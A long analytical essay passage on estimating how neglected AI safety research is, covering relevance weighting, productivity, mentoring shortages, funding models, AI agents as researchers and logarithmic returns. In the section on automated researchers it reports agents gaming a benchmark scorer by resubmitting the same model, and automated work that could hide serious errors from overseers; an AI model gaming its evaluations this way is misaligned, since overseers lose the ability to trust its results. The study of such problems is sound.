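Even on the sceptics' view, the count needs correcting. Buck guessed that the dedicated safety community had done about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. If that held in the invented example, the 600 core workers would be 70 per cent of a total of about 860, and the 10,000 adjacent researchers would count as 260 people, a relevance of 2.6 per cent. 1/R would then fall by a factor of 1.4. Someone who prefers 5 per cent would disagree with him, but the difference changes the 80,000 Hours neglectedness score by only about a fifth of a point.

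Other disagreements are much larger. A commenter who signed as Vojta wondered how much less useful research becomes when the researcher does not know about the risk it might reduce, and would not have been surprised by any loss from 10 to 98 per cent. With a 10 per cent loss, 10,000 people doing otherwise fully relevant work would count as 9,000, and with a 98 per cent loss they would count as 200. A count of papers cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what a solution would look like. Studies of present models may transfer well if advanced AI comes from scaling up present methods, but much of that work may be useless if it comes from a quite different design. People who disagree about this will also disagree about the weights.

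The weight can also change as a field grows. Another commenter on the essay argued that general research branches into more and more directions, so a smaller share of it is relevant to any one problem unless that problem becomes a focus of the field. If so, the work of the next thousand academics would be less relevant to the problem than past work was on average.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with the essay's central point, but replied that most causes benefit from outside work, so counting it lowers the priority of AI safety only if AI safety benefits more than the others. In the earlier comparison between problem A, with 100 workers, and problem B, with 1,000, suppose that adjacent fields double the effort on each. The totals become 200 and 2,000, so A is still ten times as neglected. But if each problem receives the equivalent of 500 outside workers, the totals are 600 and 1,500,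 and A is only 2.5 times as neglected. Todd expected the correction to be larger for causes that appear very small, as AI safety did in 2020. The essay's author answered that the absolute level also matters, because people planning their work need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them.

If more academics moved into AI safety, the effect on a newcomer would depend on the research they planned to do. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, notes that a PhD might become less worthwhile as "academic-style" safety research becomes less neglected. Someone planning research that no university department would reward has less reason to change their plans.

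### Tools and side effects

The weighted total counts every adjacent researcher as a fraction of a core worker, which implies that each one lowers the value of the next person to join. That is true when the adjacent researcher solves a problem the newcomer would otherwise have solved, but not when they build a tool the newcomer can use.

Suppose 600 core workers get software that makes each of them *m* times as productive, and returns are logarithmic. Progress is then *a* log(600*m*) = *a* log *m* + *a* log 600. The software adds a fixed amount of progress, *a* log *m*, and an extra core worker still adds about *a*/600. With linear returns, the extra worker would add *m* times as much as before. It doesn't make sense in either case to put the toolmakers in the denominator, however useful their work is.

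Outside progress can raise the value of core work more directly when a problem has several necessary parts. One commenter on the essay gave the example of alignment and robustness, both of which we probably need to solve. If the chance of success is the product of the chances of solving each, and adjacent researchers raise the chance for robustness from 20 to 80 per cent, each percentage point that core workers add on alignment is worth four times as much. Adding those researchers to R would lower the estimate of marginal value even though the actual value has risen.

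Academia may also train researchers. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing papers gives researchers the close feedback they need and that universities provide mentors. Buck was less sure, because he had the impression that most people doing safety research in academia have supervisors with little to say about long-term alignment.

Some adjacent work could make the problem worse, because methods that make a system more dependable often make it more capable or easier to sell. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many safety properties are closely tied to general capabilities, so a developer can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. It recommends reporting how closely scores on new safety benchmarks track capabilities. On this view, the important measure is differential progress, or how much safety improves relative to capabilities. One of the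 essay's critics thought that most mainstream AI research was neutral or favoured capabilities.

Giving harmful work a negative weight in R would be a mistake, because a lab that speeds up dangerous systems does not reopen research opportunities that other people have already used up, as a smaller R would imply. The lab makes the risk larger or leaves less time to deal with it, so its effect belongs in the estimates of scale and solvability. Any useful safety results it produces still count towards R.

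## Why researchers cannot be added up as equal units

The relevance-weighted total discounts people in adjacent fields but still counts every core worker as one. Dollars can be counted equally because one buys as much as another, but two people who both work full-time on the same problem may differ enormously in what they achieve.

Effective effort allows for this by giving each person a weight:

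E = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A person's weight is their productivity relative to some standard researcher, multiplied by the relevance of their work. A raw count gives everyone a weight of 1. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer of weight w adds progress in proportion to w/E, where E is the total weight of everyone already in the field.

Head counts can still give an accurate comparison between fields when individual researchers differ in productivity, as long as average productivity is the same in both fields. In the earlier example, problem A had 100 workers and problem B had 1,000. If the averages are equal, B has ten times as much effective effort. But if A's workers are on average three times as productive as B's, they do as much as 300 of B's workers would, and A is only 3.3 times as neglected. Averages can differ that much only if individuals also differ a lot.

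### How unequal research output is

*Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) analysed 229 datasets on the productivity of about 625,000 people in occupations including research, politics, sport and sales. It tried to explain why productivity is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a very large share of the total. It used the framework of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings attention and resources that make later success easier.

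Some of the best-known examples of unequal performance are extreme. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people* reports that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. The top 1 per cent of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. Other fields are much less unequal. Across fields, the top 1 per cent account for anywhere from 4 per cent to over 80 per cent of the total, and in less complex jobs, such as a cook's, performance follows an ordinary bell curve.

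People often repeat that the top 10 per cent of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) uses this claim as an example, and warns that differences in performance matter a great deal but that people often oversell them. The figure is also ambiguous, because the top tenth receives 83 per cent of all citations if it compares the two groups' totals, but only 36 per cent if it compares the average scientist in each group.

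Citations and sales measure output, which may be much more unequal than value. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* doubted that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long is 25 times as talented. More likely, the author and the marketing team are only slightly better, but the winner takes most of the sales. The commenter thought citations work the same way, because researchers tend to cite the same paper even when it is not much better than the alternatives. Without that paper, another would have collected most of its citations, and science would have lost little.

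Value could also be more unequal than output. Someone from MATS, a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers, found it plausible that the top one to five scholars account for most of the impact. The comment came in a discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a review of one cohort, when MATS had only begun to collect the data that would test this. *Do application features predict post-program publications*, an unsigned analysis of MATS fellows, measures outcomes by their later papers and citations, but acknowledges that publication misses other kinds of impact.

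### A field that loses its top tenth

If the top ten researchers in a field of 100 produce half of its 100 units of output, they average 5 units each and the other 90 average about 0.56. The table shows what happens if ten people leave, and how much one newcomer of ordinary productivity then adds.

| | Everyone stays | The top ten leave | Ten others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90 | 90 |
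| Output | 100 | 50 | 94 |
| Increase in headcount from one newcomer | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Increase in output from one ordinary newcomer | 0.56% | 1.1% | 0.59% |

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and the top ten produce half its output. If those ten leave, the headcount falls by 10 per cent but output falls by 50 per cent, and the field would need 90 ordinary recruits to make up the loss. The field looks only slightly more neglected by headcount, but if returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of an ordinary newcomer has doubled. If ten ordinary researchers leave instead, the headcount falls by the same amount but output falls by only about 6 per cent.

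The count is also a poor guide for anyone thinking of joining the original field. It implies that one more person would add 1 per cent, but an ordinary newcomer would add just over half that, and someone as productive as the top ten would add five times as much.

A real field might lose less than 50 per cent of its output. If the top ten owe part of their output to cumulative advantage, some of the money and attention they received would pass to other people, whose output would rise. But the loss could be larger than 50 per cent if the ten who leave were supervising the rest.

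A raw count of researchers is most likely to mislead in small fields, which are the ones people call neglected. When productivity is heavy-tailed, the average for a small group depends on whether it happens to include one of the few exceptional people. This chance variation tends to even out in a field of tens of thousands, but it may not in a field of 100.

### Matching people to problems

The same person can also contribute more to one problem than to another. In *Against neglectedness*, Cooper argued that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, for reasons that are partly personal and partly circumstantial and may not carry over to a different cause. Cooper thought that this effect could be much larger than any effect of diminishing returns. The essay concludes that, for people who work on problems directly, a cause's value depends on the person, so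 each pairing of person and cause should be evaluated separately.

80,000 Hours replied in a comment that its framework already scores personal fit separately, and that fit can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. If problem A offers ten times the marginal value of problem B by headcount, someone who would be twenty times as productive on B as on A would still do twice as much good on B. A hundredfold difference in fit equals four points on the neglectedness scale, which is more than the gap between any two of the rival totals for AI safety.

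The reply answers only half of the objection. Multiplying by personal fit corrects the estimate for the person choosing, as Cooper asked, but the people already working on the problem still enter R as equal units.

Personal fit is also hard to know in advance. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another part of the unsigned analysis, compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. These figures probably understate what an application can reveal, because they cover only people MATS had already selected and the ratings seem to reflect little more than an overall impression. Still, if a specialised programme with thousands of applications struggles to predict performance, a student comparing two careers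 should put little trust in an estimate that they would be twenty times as good at one of them.

### Supervisors and the people they supervise

How much a junior researcher achieves depends on who is available to supervise them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor juniors. Each senior researcher can take on a limited number of juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they mostly judge this by having worked with the candidate or by asking a trusted colleague who has.

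Suppose a field has 50 senior researchers, each able to supervise four juniors, and 300 juniors who want to work in it. The seniors can supervise only 200 of them. Another junior would add nothing, while another senior would add their own work and that of four more juniors. Either would raise a raw count of 350 people by the same 0.29 per cent. The example is extreme, since juniors can usually do something useful on their own, but it shows how two people in the same field can have very different marginal values.

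Fellowships show how much supervision new researchers need. MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, the 2,000 or more people expected to graduate from technical fellowships in 2026 would need nearly 1,200 mentoring places, about twice McAleese's count of the whole technical field. Fewer mentors could fill those places, because one person can mentor in several fellowships, especially now that MATS runs three a year, and other programmes may give each mentor more fellows. It may be harder to find supervisors for the same people once they want permanent jobs.

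Volunteers to mentor were not scarce, however. For the summer 2025 MATS cohort, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. But MATS may have thought many of them unsuitable, and mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is a smaller commitment than managing an employee. Some of the larger organisations in the interviews had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, based on fewer interviews in governance than in technical research. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, the interviewer, John Teichman, said that MATS had not expressly checked.

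People other than senior researchers are also in short supply. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives who have run teams of 30 or more, founders, communicators and mid-career professionals. The article is not fully independent of the interview study, because it reports the views of Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS who also advised on that study. However, 80,000 Hours says that other leaders in the field tell it similar things. The evidence for a shortage of founders is mostly anecdotal.

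Weighting researchers by their publications can undercount research managers. 80,000 Hours says that managers often do not need to be great researchers, and that experience as a project manager or executive coach can be enough. Someone with that background might never write a paper, and so would have a weight of zero, yet could make a whole team more productive.

Experienced people also find it difficult to get in. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called the move into the field the most complicated career change they had ever made. The number of people who want to join and the number of fellowship graduates are therefore poor guides to how quickly these shortages will end. Some people would look at the shortages instead of the count.

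### Funding and talent

Money can also change what an extra person is worth. The 80,000 Hours comment on Cooper's essay suggested a formula for the effective resources that go to a problem:

E = F^0.5 × T^0.5

In this formula, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function, F is funding and T is talent. It was meant to capture cases in which funding has grown without matching growth in talent, making an extra person more valuable.

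Whether an extra person does become more valuable depends on how returns diminish. If they are logarithmic, progress is

X = a log E = 0.5a log F + 0.5a log T

Funding and talent are now in separate terms, so one more person adds 0.5a/T, or 0.5/T if a is 1, regardless of F. Quadrupling the funding doesn't change the value of an extra person. So if returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours itself assumes, the formula does not produce the effect the commenter wanted.

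It does if returns fall more slowly. Suppose that the value of another unit of E falls as E^−η, where a smaller η means a slower fall and η = 1 is the logarithmic case. One more person then adds an amount proportional to

F^((1−η)/2) × T^(−(1+η)/2)

At η = 0.5, the value of an extra person is proportional to F^0.25 × T^−0.75, so quadrupling the funding multiplies it by 4^0.25, or about 1.4. If returns fall faster than logarithmically, more funding lowers that value. At η = 2, for example, quadrupling the funding halves it.

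In the logarithmic case, one more person adds 0.5a/T and one more dollar adds 0.5a/F, so someone choosing a career should compare fields by staff alone, and a donor should compare them by funding alone. 80,000 Hours scores fields on both measures and uses the lower score, which could mislead either of them.

The comment suggested the formula without giving evidence for the exponents. The formula also makes money and people easy to substitute for each other. A field that lost three-quarters of its people would have the same effective resources if its funding quadrupled. That is hard to believe of a field short of supervisors, unless the money attracts new ones.

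The same formula can describe a milder version of the supervision limit if senior researchers replace funding and juniors replace talent. In the field with 50 seniors and 300 juniors, and with logarithmic returns, another junior still adds 0.5a/300, but another senior adds 0.5a/50, which is six times as much.

### AI systems as research labour

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, and no headcount includes them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested what such systems can do on ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. (Anthropic's research blog has the same paper under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

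For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up and apply it to a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks for that failure. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed, averaged so that a method got nothing unless it improved on every benchmark. The program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

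For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

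Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents tried one method after another and learned from the scores. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, either every human idea scored zero or the best one failed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to get ahead. The 28 participants also may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at the leading companies may have more time and resources. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can search for methods on a large scale, but it does not show how many people an agent is equivalent to.

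An AI agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the computing for training runs and the other agents that review and check the work. One researcher who used all eight hours would cost $1,200. Anyone with the budget can run more agents, which would increase a field's spending but not its headcount.

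The right weight for an agent depends on the task. These failures already had benchmarks, so a program could tell whether a method had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, and that automated work on it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a system. Thousands of hours of such work might add nothing to effective effort. Chen and colleagues found some cheating even with benchmarks, in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

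*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports agents that outperformed human researchers, in this case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers is what limits progress in alignment, since there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Both studies come at least partly from Anthropic, which sells the models used for the agents in the newer study.

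AI labour could make some people less valuable and others more so. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. They also expected judgement about which research is worth doing to become more important. In the invented field, adding agents that do juniors' work would lower the value of another junior, but it would raise the value of another senior only if returns fall more slowly than logarithmically.

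Chen and colleagues gave 30 agent runs a human researcher's idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which seems to contradict what those organisations expect. But the experiment did not test the judgement needed to decide which failures matter and how to measure them, because someone had already made those decisions. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. A newcomer who plans to improve scores on existing benchmarks now competes with agents that cost $4 an hour, while one who can devise a good test for a failure that nobody yet measures gives those agents more to work on.

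## The assumption of logarithmic returns

Someone with a perfect measure of effective effort would still need to know how fast the value of an extra researcher falls as a field grows. Most of the calculations so far have assumed logarithmic returns, under which one more person is worth ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000.

### Why each doubling might buy the same benefit

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that logarithmic returns should be common wherever people work on many different problems, as they do in a research field or a campaign for a set of related laws. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, though only in the sense that Moore's law is a law, as a good first approximation. He makes four assumptions:

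- The area contains many separate problems, each with its own benefit and its own difficulty, meaning the amount of work needed to solve it.
- The difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average than easier ones.
- No single problem is worth far more than the next best.

Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one year of work each, ten that take about ten years and ten that take about 100. Suppose also that a problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it, so each group offers roughly the same total benefit. Researchers who start with the easiest problems need about ten years of work for the first group, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. Returns are logarithmic because each equal gain takes about ten times as much work as the one before.

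This assumes that researchers know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt considers three ways in which they might choose:

- **Optimal selection:** they take the problems in order of benefit per unit of work, which requires knowing both the benefits and the difficulties.
- **Difficulty-based selection:** they solve the easiest problem first, whatever its benefit.
- **Naive selection:** they know nothing about the problems, so they work on all of them at once with equal resources.

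Under optimal selection, the same argument works if problems are grouped by benefit per unit of work. If difficulties span several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, this ratio also spans several orders of magnitude, and over some central range each order of magnitude holds about the same total benefit. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between those of optimal and naive selection. If both kinds of selection give roughly logarithmic returns, real fields probably do too.

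### One hundred problems

Cotton-Barratt tested naive selection in a spreadsheet. His example has 100 problems of equal benefit. The first takes one unit of work and each later one takes 5 per cent more work than the one before, so the last takes about 125 units. All 100 take about 2,610 units. He gives the total as 2,484, which is the sum for the first 99. The error doesn't affect his comparisons, which stop at 2,000 units.

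After 200 units under naive selection, 16 problems are solved and the other 84 have each received about two units. Solving the next one requires giving all 84 another 0.1 units each, or 8.7 units in total. After 1,000 units, 58 problems are solved and the next takes 34 units. After 2,000 units, 81 are solved and the next takes 47.

The table compares these figures with the easiest-first order, which is also the optimal order here because the benefits are equal.

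| Increase in resources | Fall in marginal value under the logarithmic rule | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 1,000 | 5 times | 4.5 times | 3.9 times |
| From 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |

Solving the easiest problems first gives almost exactly logarithmic returns. Working on problems in parallel gives returns that fall more slowly, because as problems are solved, the same resources go to fewer remaining ones. The gap is smaller in larger fields. With 200 problems instead of 100, Cotton-Barratt found that marginal value falls by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns.

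He doubts that this distortion matters much in practice. It happens because the model's fixed list of problems gradually runs out, whereas in most fields more work raises more questions. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The rule fails both early and late in a field. Suppose researchers solve the 100 problems in order of difficulty, and the rule is fitted to the middle of the range. After one unit, the rule implies that a second unit, which doubles the total, would solve about 14 problems, but the next problem alone takes slightly more than one unit. After 2,610 units, all 100 problems are solved, but the rule still gives the next unit a positive value.

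Early in a field, each doubling also achieves more than the one before. In the same example, going from 10 to 20 units solves six more problems, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 solves 14. Cotton-Barratt reports some evidence that real fields behave like this. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. With square-root returns, four times as many people produce twice as many first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of such people measures progress. But if the finding is right, the size of a new field matters less than the logarithmic rule implies, which is a problem for relying on counts because people most often call a field neglected when it is new.

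The rule also fails if one discovery is worth much more than all the others, because progress then comes mostly in a single jump. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommends his model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, or perhaps a mixture of that model and the logarithmic rule. The choice of model matters for AI safety, where some researchers hope for one general method of aligning advanced systems and others expect many partial improvements.

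The assumption that difficulty and benefit are unrelated can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that problems are evenly spread over orders of magnitude of difficulty, as before, but that a problem's benefit is proportional to D^s, where D is its difficulty. Each unit of work then yields D^(s−1). The total work R needed to reach difficulty D is roughly proportional to D, so marginal value is proportional to R^(s−1). If s is zero, this is the logarithmic rule. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes true, s is negative and marginal value falls faster. At s = −0.5, an extra person is worth about 32 times as much in a field a tenth the size. If harder problems are more valuable, s is positive and the smaller field's advantage shrinks, to about threefold at s = 0.5.

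### Returns that fall more slowly

Logarithmic returns belong to a larger family, called isoelastic returns, in which marginal value falls at a constant proportional rate:

marginal value = A × R^−η

Here A is a constant, and η (eta) is the percentage by which marginal value falls when resources grow by one per cent. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic. If η is 0.5, total benefit grows with the square root of resources, as in Wagner-Döbler's new fields. If η is 0, returns are linear.

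The value of η depends on how many opportunities of each quality are available. Suppose that the amount of money one could spend at a cost-effectiveness of x or better is c/x^α, where c and α are constants. This is a Pareto distribution, in which there are a few excellent opportunities and many mediocre ones. If donors fund the best first, then after they have spent R, the next opportunity has the cost-effectiveness at which

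R = c/x^α, so x = (c/R)^(1/α)

Marginal value is therefore proportional to R^(−1/α), and η = 1/α. In Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems, α is about 1. A problem ten times harder is a tenth as cost-effective, and reaching it takes about ten times as much total work.

The table shows what different values of η imply for two problems with the same curve that differ only in how many resources they have received. The last column uses the roughly 3,000-fold gap between annual spending on global health and on factory farming.

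| η | Extra room for spending if the donor accepts a tenth of the cost-effectiveness | Ratio of marginal values when one field is 10 times larger | When one field is 3,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as much | 10 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 3.2 | 55 |
| 0.375 | About 460 times as much | 2.4 | 20 |
| 0 | Unlimited room at the same cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 |

The 0.375 comes from Open Philanthropy, which used it in 2021 to model the returns to funding charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A low η makes sense for such charities, because a programme that works in one district can often do nearly the same good in the next. Open Philanthropy made a similar judgement in October 2023, in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, that the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal recommendations falls less with more funding than that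 of its own other grants tends to. We can't infer the η of a research field from either, because nobody can solve the same research problem twice. But a research funder may also face a low η if there are many mediocre projects and few excellent ones.

The 80,000 Hours neglectedness score gives two points for every tenfold difference in resources, which is right only if η is 1. If η is 0.5, a tenfold difference should be worth one point, and if η is 0.375, only three-quarters of a point. The solvability score can correct for this only if whoever assigns it has an estimate of η. A low η reduces the harm from an inaccurate count, but also makes an accurate one less informative. For AI safety, the rival headcounts imply a fourfold range of marginal values at η = 1, but only a twofold range at η = 0.5.

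### Progress that keeps a steady pace

The oldest evidence for logarithmic returns comes from the history of science. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate even though the resources spent on science grow exponentially. The logarithm of those resources also rises at a steady rate, so discoveries grow with the logarithm of resources. Rescher explained this by the limits of scientific instruments, which would apply only in some fields. Cotton-Barratt reached the same prediction from his own model before he knew of Rescher's work, so he was not fitting the model to Rescher's data.

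The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that using up the easy discoveries may not fully explain this pattern. Steady progress shows only that output has not kept up with spending. The graph would look the same if regulators made each drug harder to approve, or if historians tend to recognise about the same number of great discoveries in each decade.

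If the rule holds, such trends can give an estimate of solvability. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research funding grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months every decade. Each 3 per cent increase in funding therefore adds 0.6 months, and a doubling would add about 14 months. The calculation assumes that research caused the gain and that nothing else made gains easier or harder to achieve over time.

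### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected more systematic data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing an industry's rate of productivity growth by the number of researchers working on it, and found that it had fallen sharply in many industries. The best-known case is the computer chip. Doubling the density of transistors about every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

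Whether this shows diminishing returns depends on what one counts as a benefit. Returns are close to logarithmic if the benefit is each doubling of density, since a steady rate of doubling took exponentially more researchers. But returns increased if the benefit is the number of transistors. Density that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years, so with 18 times as many researchers, each one was on average adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971.

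Someone trying to do good usually cares about absolute amounts, such as the number of lives saved, so the second calculation is often more relevant. Which measure suits chips is less clear, because a million extra transistors mattered far more in 1971 than they do now. Cotton-Barratt reconciles exponential growth with his rule by noting that if each breakthrough multiplies performance instead of adding a fixed amount to it, logarithmic growth in the number of breakthroughs can produce exponential growth in chip density.

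Crop yields are a better test because their absolute growth is modest. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises data showing that yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. At that rate, both yields and the amount added each year rise about 1.8-fold in 40 years. The annual gain per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 3.3 to 13. If accumulated effort grew by the same factor as annual effort, this implies an η of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. So returns diminished even in absolute terms, though more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. A tenfold difference in effort would correspond to a five- to sixfold difference in marginal value.

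Asterisk disputes that these numbers measure ideas at all. Crop yields could stagnate because farmers are slow to buy better seeds, even if scientists are developing them as fast as ever. It relies on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. The average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending was 50 per cent higher than in 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure that it rose. To check that firms were not just patenting smaller advances, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms.

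That would be good news for research, but it leaves the question about neglectedness mostly open. Someone choosing between a field of 100 and a field of 1,000 today needs to compare them at the same moment. Bloom and Fort compare the same industries at different times, between which researchers gained computers, better instruments and everything their predecessors had learned. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but adds that people are getting better at finding them, so the rate of progress depends on the balance between the two. Patents per dollar could therefore stay constant over 40 years even if, in any single year, doubling the number of researchers would produce far less than twice as many patents.

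Estimating η in this way requires a measure of progress. Crop scientists can weigh a harvest and chip makers can count transistors, but AI safety researchers have no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can make such an estimate for their field.

### What grant-size studies show

Studies of research grants seem to offer a more direct test, since they compare people with different amounts of money. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers in Quebec. They compared the grants each received from 1998 to 2012 with the papers each published from 2000 to 2013, using the equation

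log Q = log a + β log K

where Q is output, K is annual funding and a is a constant. The slope β is the percentage increase in output that goes with one per cent more funding, so it equals 1 − η. A slope below 1 means diminishing returns, and a slope above 1 means increasing returns.

| Output measured | β, all researchers | β, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, health | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Articles, natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 |
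| Articles, social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Top-cited articles, natural sciences and engineering | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Top-cited articles, social sciences | 0.08 | 0.38 |

With everyone included, every slope is far below 1. At β = 0.08, an extra dollar yields about eight times as much for a researcher with a tenth of the funding. But removing a few per cent of the researchers makes returns in natural sciences and engineering nearly constant for articles and increasing for top-cited articles. The outliers removed included the 20 best-funded researchers in each field. In health, these 20 received 27 times as much money as their colleagues and published six times as much.

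The method may explain some of this. About a fifth of the researchers received no grants, and zero has no logarithm, so Mongeon and colleagues must have replaced the zeros with some small number. The slopes depend on which number they chose. Many of the best-funded people were deans and heads of department, who may have put their names on applications while others did the work. Mongeon and colleagues say their data do not support any causal conclusion.

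The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, tried to act on similar evidence. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* reports that an investigator's first major grant produces about five papers on average, while a third grant of the same size produces only about one more. It also cites *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, a study by NIH staff (Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues), as evidence that the return on an extra dollar peaks when an investigator receives about $400,000 a year, and is only 25 to 40 per cent as high at $200,000 or $800,000. In May 2017 the NIH announced a cap equivalent to three major grants per person, but dropped it a month later after many researchers protested.

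Carl Bergstrom wrote on the website Calling Bullshit that the NIH's arguments for the plan were "utter nonsense". NIH staff had plotted output against funding on logarithmic axes and concluded that returns were diminishing because the curve flattened. But a curve can flatten on such a graph while returns are increasing. Suppose that one grant yields 1 paper, two grants yield 4 and four grants yield 12. The curve flattens because the first doubling of funding quadruples output and the second only triples it. Returns still increase, because the second grant adds 3 papers and the third and fourth add an average of 4 each.

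Bergstrom claimed only that the graphs could not settle whether returns were increasing. He mentioned another researcher's attempt to redraw the data on ordinary axes, which suggested that returns increase at first and diminish later. His objection may also apply to the $400,000 peak, if the curve behind it shows the proportional growth of output rather than the extra output per dollar. It does not apply to the comparison of first and third grants, which involves no graph, or to the Quebec slopes, since a straight line with a slope below 1 on logarithmic axes means diminishing returns.

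Most other studies have similar findings. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of grant size and scientific performance. Seventeen found that larger grants had no effect, a negative effect, or stagnant or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits but did not check whether returns eventually diminish. The threshold varied from about $250,000 in one American study to $4.5 million in another.

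### Returns to one researcher and returns to a field

This is fairly strong evidence that giving one person more and more money eventually works badly, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of a field. Aagaard and colleagues deliberately left out research on whole disciplines, institutions and countries because they were interested in how to divide money among individuals and groups.

Diminishing returns for a single researcher also have different causes from diminishing returns across a field. A researcher with three grants spends more time on applications, administration and supervision, and has limited time. Someone else opening a new laboratory doesn't add to that researcher's workload. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about a field using up its easier problems, which would happen even if every researcher had the same budget.

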